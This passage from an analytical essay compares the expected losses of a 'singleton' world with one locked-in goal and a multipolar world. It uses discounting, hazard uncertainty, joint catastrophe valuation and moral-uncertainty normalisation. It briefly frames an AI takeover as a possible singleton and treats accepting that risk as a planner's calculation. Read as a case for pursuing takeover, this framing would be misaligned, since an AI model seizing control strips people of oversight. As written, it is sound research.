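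The very low limits depend on a high value placed on being alive. The published results imply that present consumption is about 47,000 times the level at which life would be worth nothing. With θ at 1.5, people already have more than 99% of the highest possible utility, and a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's paper. Using Jones's figure in the same calculation raises the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 16% when θ is 1.5, and from 0.001% to about 8% when θ is 2. Bounded utility still makes the planner more cautious, but much of the difference between the two papers comes from how they value being alive.

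Growiec and Prettner list other reasons for care. Their formula uses θ for both caution about extinction and the wish to spread consumption evenly over time, though the two may be unrelated. They also warn that the decision may fall to a few political or company leaders who are unusually willing to take risks. If AI cured diseases as well as speeding up growth, the gamble would look better at any value of θ.

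Neither model compares a singleton with a multipolar world. In Growiec and Prettner's model, a successful takeover resembles a singleton with the right goal, and extinction resembles a singleton whose wrong goal destroys everything. But the model's alternative is a world with no AI catastrophes. A multipolar world with its own terminal hazard would be less attractive, so the planner should accept a somewhat riskier singleton if it would remove that hazard.

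### Why several catastrophes need a joint valuation

A singleton might prevent wars, pandemics and other disasters all at once. *Averting Catastrophes* (2015), by the economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck, shows why the value of preventing them all can't be found by adding up the value of preventing each one alone. In their model, each kind of catastrophe strikes at random and permanently reduces consumption, and society can prevent it by permanently giving up a share of consumption.

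Let wᵢ be the largest share that society would pay to remove catastrophe i alone, and W the largest share it would pay to remove a whole set of them. When θ is not 1, these are related by

(1 − W)^(1−θ) − 1 = Σ [(1 − wᵢ)^(1−θ) − 1].

If θ = 2 and society would pay 20% of its consumption to remove each of two catastrophes, the formula gives 33% for removing both, not 40%. If prevention costs 19% in each case, either project is worthwhile by itself. Together they cost 34% of consumption (1 − 0.81²), which is more than the 33% society would pay, so it should fund only one. Paying for the first project makes everyone poorer, so the sacrifice for the second hurts more.

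With five such catastrophes, the separate estimates of what people should give up to avert each one add up to 100% of consumption, while the estimate for averting all five together is 56%. Someone who justifies a singleton by adding up the value of removing each danger may therefore greatly overstate what people should give up for it.

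## What happens when several assumptions change together

Changing a single assumption has reversed the ranking several times. But comparing the two futures requires settling every assumption at once, and the effects do not simply add up. The table lists the main reversals, followed by six new combinations starting at the row with f = 0.9. Assumptions that a row leaves out keep their baseline values. For the cautious planner, who squares probabilities under Buchak's rule, the table shows the certain loss that this planner would find equally bad.

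| Change from the baseline | Singleton's loss | Multipolar loss | Better future |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 9.1% | Multipolar |
| f = 0.1 | 5% | 9.1% | Singleton |
| Good centuries worth half (m = 0.5) | 25% | 55% | Singleton |
| One catastrophe in 100 terminal (h = 0.001) | 25% | 90% | Singleton |
| Flawed lock-in lasts 1,000 centuries on average, then full recovery | 2.5% | 9.1% | Singleton |
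| h = 0.001, discounting at 1% a year | 25% | 6.0% | Multipolar |
| Flaw delayed two centuries, discounting at 1% | 3.4% | 5.9% | Singleton |
| g = 0.25, f = 0.3 | 7.5% | 9.1% | Singleton |
| g = 0.25, f = 0.3, cautious planner | 13.1% | 9.2% | Multipolar |
| g = 1, f = 0.92, h = 0.001 | 92% | 90% | Multipolar |
| g = 1, f = 0.92, h = 0.001, cautious planner | 92% | 95% | Singleton |
| f = 0.9, m = 0.5 | 45% | 55% | Singleton |
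| m = 0.7, h = 0.001, discounting at 1% | 25% | 34% | Singleton |
| f = 1, flaw delayed three centuries, discounting at 1% | 2.5% | 5.9% | Singleton |
| g = 1, f = 0.08, discounting at 1% | 8% | 5.9% | Multipolar |
| g = 1, f = 0.08, discounting at 1%, cautious planner | 8% | 10.9% | Singleton |
| Even chance of h = 0 or h = 0.001 | 25% | 50% | Singleton |

The singleton wins most rows, but that tells us little, because many of them are reversals of a baseline that favoured the multipolar world.

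People who think value is fragile often favour a multipolar world. If f is 0.9 and nothing else changes, that world does score better, losing 9.1% while the singleton loses 45%. But people who judge a nearly right goal that harshly may be just as harsh about peaceful centuries under rulers who all have slightly wrong goals. If those centuries are worth half as much, the singleton scores better.

### How discounting and caution interact

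At a discount rate of 1% a year, terminal risk has little effect. The multipolar world loses 5.9% if none of its catastrophes is terminal, 6.0% if one in 100 is, and only 9.1% if all of them are. A low m still matters because it reduces the value of every good century, including the next one. With m at 0.7 and h at 0.001, discounting cuts the multipolar loss from 93% to 34%, which is still more than the singleton's 25%.

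With discounting, fragility also matters little if the damage comes late. Suppose a wrong goal does no harm for three centuries and then destroys everything. Without discounting, the singleton's expected loss is 50%. At a discount rate of 1% a year, it is 0.5 × e^(−3), or about 2.5%. Doubling f doubles the loss, but each extra century of delay divides it by about 2.7.

Caution had almost no effect on a multipolar world that always recovers, because its setbacks average out over a million years. Discounting at 1% a year prevents this averaging by putting 63% of the weight on the next century, which has roughly a 10% chance of a catastrophe. This future then becomes close to a single gamble, and squaring the probabilities raises its loss from 5.9% to 10.9%.

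Changing several assumptions together can reverse the ranking twice. Suppose a singleton has a small but certain flaw that destroys 8% of all value, while the multipolar world loses 9.1%. A planner who doesn't discount and isn't cautious prefers the singleton. If the planner discounts at 1%, the multipolar world ranks higher. If the planner is also cautious, the singleton ranks higher again.

### Averaging over an uncertain hazard

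Suppose the hazard h is equally likely to be 0 or 0.001 and stays constant for the whole million years. Without setbacks, the multipolar world keeps everything if h is 0 and 10% if h is 0.001, which averages 55%. The average hazard is 0.0005, but if h were certain to be 0.0005, the world would keep only 20%. Including the baseline's setbacks lowers the 55% to about 50% and hardly changes the 20%.

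The two answers differ because the first small increase in hazard has most of the effect. Raising the hazard from 0 to 0.0005 lowers the figure by 80 percentage points, while raising it from 0.0005 to 0.001 lowers it by only another ten. Thorstad's Simple Model in *High risk, low reward* shows the same pattern. An even chance of a 20% or a 0.1% risk per century makes the future worth about 500 centuries, but a single risk of about 10%, the average of the two, makes it worth only nine.

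A commenter on *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a forum post criticising Thorstad, complains that academic critics of longtermism tend to neglect this kind of uncertainty. The commenter prefers Tarsney's (2023) treatment in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*. Tarsney explains that a fixed but unknown hazard acts like one that falls over time, because survival is evidence that the hazard was low all along. Someone who starts with even odds on the two values of h should be 73% confident that h is zero after 1,000 good centuries and 95% confident after 3,000.

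Uncertainty about h makes the multipolar world easier to defend. When h was known, the two futures scored equally at h = 0.000044. If h is either 0 or 0.001, they score equally when the higher value has a probability of about 20%, which makes the average hazard 0.0002. A cautious planner gains less from the uncertainty. If the two values are equally likely, squaring the probabilities to represent caution lowers the share of value that the multipolar world keeps from 50% to 29%.

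Uncertain discount rates follow the same mathematics. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, argued that we should average discount factors, the weights that each rate gives to a future benefit, instead of the rates themselves. If xᵢ is a possible rate and cᵢ its probability, the effective rate at time t is

R(t) = Σ cᵢxᵢe^(−xᵢt) / Σ cᵢe^(−xᵢt).

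The exponential terms with the highest rates shrink fastest, so R(t) falls towards the lowest rate with nonzero probability. If each xᵢ is a hazard instead, R(t) is the average hazard among the worlds that survive to time t.

For example, suppose the right discount rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1% a year. A benefit 1,000 years away then counts for either 37% of its full value or almost nothing. The average is 18%, which corresponds to a constant rate of 0.17%. Discounting at the average rate of 0.55% would instead reduce the benefit to 0.4% of its full value.

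The economist Christian Gollier once reached the opposite result by averaging the future value of money invested today. The effective rate then rises towards the highest possible rate, and in this example it is 0.93%. In *How Should the Distant Future Be Discounted when Discount Rates are Uncertain?*, Gollier and Weitzman (2009) showed that both methods give the same falling rate if people choose the best saving plan for whatever rate turns out to be right and the calculation adjusts the probabilities for risk.

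This works only if the uncertainty persists. *Discounting the distant future* (Newell and Pizer, 2003) measures the effect with two centuries of American interest rates and states it for rates that are highly correlated over time. If h took a new random value every century, the good and bad draws would average out, and the multipolar world would keep only about 20%.

### When one assumption is evidence about another

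The numbers in the model may also depend on one another. *Which World Gets Saved* (Trammell 2018) gives an example. Human violence may keep declining until it disappears, or some rage may always remain and keep producing wars and mass torture. An asteroid would destroy either kind of world, but a deliberate nuclear war is more likely in the violent kind. Preventing the war therefore tends to save violent worlds, whose futures may be worth less.

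Suppose violent and peaceful worlds are equally likely, and that war would destroy 90% of the violent ones and 10% of the peaceful ones. If a peaceful future is worth 1 and a violent one −0.5, the average future would be worth 0.25 if every world survived. But nine in ten of the worlds that peace efforts save are violent, so the average saved world is worth −0.35.

Commenters on the post questioned how much a narrowly avoided war would reveal, because many nuclear risks come from accidents and people's behaviour may depend more on their situation than on a fixed human nature. Trammell agreed that preventing accidental war might save much the same worlds as deflecting asteroids, but replied that any effort to prevent deliberate attacks still disproportionately saves violent worlds.

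A similar link seems likely in a multipolar world. Assadi names three things that could stop competition from producing a world almost nobody wants: a world government, strong coordination among states, or a strong advantage for defenders. The last two would probably also reduce terminal catastrophes, so worlds with a high h may tend to have a low m.

This correlation raises the multipolar world's score, because terminal catastrophes then mostly destroy centuries that were worth less anyway. Suppose that half of possible worlds have h = 0 and m = 1, and half have h = 0.001 and m = 0.5. The expected loss is 52%, compared with 62% if h and m had the same averages but varied independently.

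For a singleton, correlation has the opposite effect. Careless builders may be more likely both to choose a wrong goal and to choose a very bad one. If g and f are both 0.2 in half of cases and both 0.8 in the other half, each still averages 0.5, but the singleton's expected loss rises from 25% to 34%.

A world that cannot coordinate against catastrophe may also lock in worse goals, which matters if people turn to a singleton only when the danger is high. Suppose half of worlds coordinate well, have no terminal hazard and would build a singleton that loses 5%. The other half have a terminal hazard h of 0.001 and would end up with a conqueror whose regime loses 81%. Singletons lose 43% on average, so replacing a multipolar world that loses 90% appears to save 47 percentage points. But the worlds in enough danger to turn to a singleton are the ones that would get the conqueror, so the replacement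 saves them only nine points.

### Uncertainty about moral assumptions

Whether to discount the future, and how bad a near miss is, are partly moral questions that further evidence may never settle. In *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, MacAskill and Ord (2018) argue for treating moral uncertainty much like any other kind where possible. Under their approach, a decision-maker multiplies the strength of each theory's reasons for an option by the probability that the theory is right, adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total. They defend this approach against "My Favorite Theory", the rule of following whichever theory seems most likely.

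To add up the results, we need a scale that the theories share. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, show how much the total depends on which scale we choose. Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's wellbeing, and average utilitarianism by the average. If we set the two theories' stakes equal in worlds of one person, total utilitarianism determines almost every real decision that affects population size, because its stakes grow with the number of people and there are billions of us. If we set the stakes equal in worlds of 10¹⁰⁰ people instead, average utilitarianism determines almost all of these decisions.

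The same thing happens with discounting. Suppose h is 0.001 and a planner is unsure whether to discount at zero or 1% a year. The singleton is ahead by 65 percentage points at the zero rate, but the multipolar world is ahead by 19 points at 1%. The table shows how likely the zero rate must be before the singleton ranks higher overall.

| Method | What the two views must agree on | Break-even probability of the zero rate |
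|---|---|---|
| Standard value | The value of a good moment today | 0.003% |
| Best-zero | The gap between the reference future and an empty world | 23% |
| Range or variance, within this choice | The gap between the two options | 50% |

A planner who gives the zero rate a 10% probability should therefore choose the singleton under the first method and the multipolar world under the other two, even though the planner's beliefs are the same in each case.

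Weitzman's averaging matches the first method because every discount factor equals 1 today. Making the views agree about a distant date instead would favour the higher rate, as Gollier's original method did. For market interest rates, people's saving decisions reconcile the two approaches, but nothing similar connects two moral views.

Fragility raises the same problem. Suppose one view sets f at 0.1 and another at 0.9, and the multipolar world always recovers. If the reference future has the same value under both views, the multipolar world ranks higher once the stricter view (f = 0.1) is at least 10% likely. If instead the world that the wrong goal produces has the same value under both views, the threshold falls to just over 1%, because the reference future is then nine times as valuable under the stricter view as under the other.

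*Beyond Existential Risk* warns that some methods, including standard value and variance, seem to let extreme views take over. One view might say that the best use of resources is a thousand times as good as ordinary uses, another a hundred thousand times, and a third ten billion times. If the probability of such views falls more slowly than their stakes rise, each outweighs the one before, and the expected value of the best use has no finite limit.

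Range normalisation, which equalises the gap between each theory's best and worst options, can also go wrong. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagine Sophie, who is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism with upper and lower limits on value and 1% confident that lying is absolutely wrong. Under range normalisation, she should not lie to a murderer at the door, even to save her family. They prefer to equalise each theory's variance across all the options she might ever face. This does better in cases like hers, but the warning about extreme views still applies. Equalising variance within each choice is easier, but it can lead to choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. Nobody has a good list of all the options that a planner for civilisation might face, so their preferred method gives no clear answer here.

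Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, suggest imagining that each moral theory sends delegates to a parliament in proportion to its probability. Under the voting rule they favour, an option with 10% of the votes has a 10% chance of winning, which gives delegates a reason to bargain.

In the discounting example, the delegates could agree to stay multipolar for three centuries and then form a singleton. The 10% who reject discounting would expect to lose about 25% by their own standards, instead of the 84% they would expect to lose under the vote. The discounters would lose about 7% instead of 8%. But discounters alive in three centuries would want to postpone the singleton again, so the agreement would have to include some way to bind them.

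### Whether the inputs are too uncertain to guide anyone

Nobody has measured g, f or m, so a reader can get either answer by choosing the inputs. Someone could therefore accept the arithmetic and still consider it useless. Gollier and Weitzman admit that cost-benefit studies of climate change can support almost any conclusion, depending on the discount rate.

Evidence from forecasting offers little help. Tarsney knows of no data set of forecasts more than a century ahead, and cites a study in which long-term technology forecasts did worse than random guesses. People can also disagree enormously about remote possibilities. One of the paper's reviewers suggested a probability as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ for a civilisation that captures the energy of whole stars or spreads at close to the speed of light. Tarsney thought this overconfident but conceded that such judgements are partly subjective.

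Using expected value makes the problem worse because a small probability can determine the result. If the reference future lasted a billion years, a 1% chance that h is zero instead of 0.001 would account for about 99% of the multipolar world's expected value.

Break-even points answer part of this objection, because readers only have to judge whether a number is above or below a threshold. Tarsney's paper takes a similar approach, comparing $1 million spent on reducing existential risk with the same sum spent on public health. In the version where civilisation spreads through space, the existential-risk spending has the higher expected value if the chance of an event that would cancel its effect is less than about 0.0135% per year.

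The break-even points also show which disagreements matter. At a discount rate of 1% a year, the multipolar loss stays between 5.9% and 9.1% however many catastrophes are terminal. That is well below the baseline singleton's 25%, so two people who both use that rate don't need to settle how many are terminal. If they instead agree that h is 0.001, they do need to settle whether to discount at all, because a rate of just 0.1% a year cuts the loss from 90% to 9.4%.

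This reply has limits, because each break-even point depends on the other assumptions. In the baseline, the multipolar world ranks higher if f is above 18%. A 1% discount rate lowers that threshold to 12%, but if the flaw also takes two centuries to appear, the threshold rises to 88%. With h at 0.001 and no discounting, the singleton scores higher even if a wrong goal destroys everything. For a person who thinks f could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 90%, the baseline doesn't settle which world ranks higher. That person would learn more by first asking whether any of the catastrophes could be terminal, because if one could, the exact value of f might not matter.
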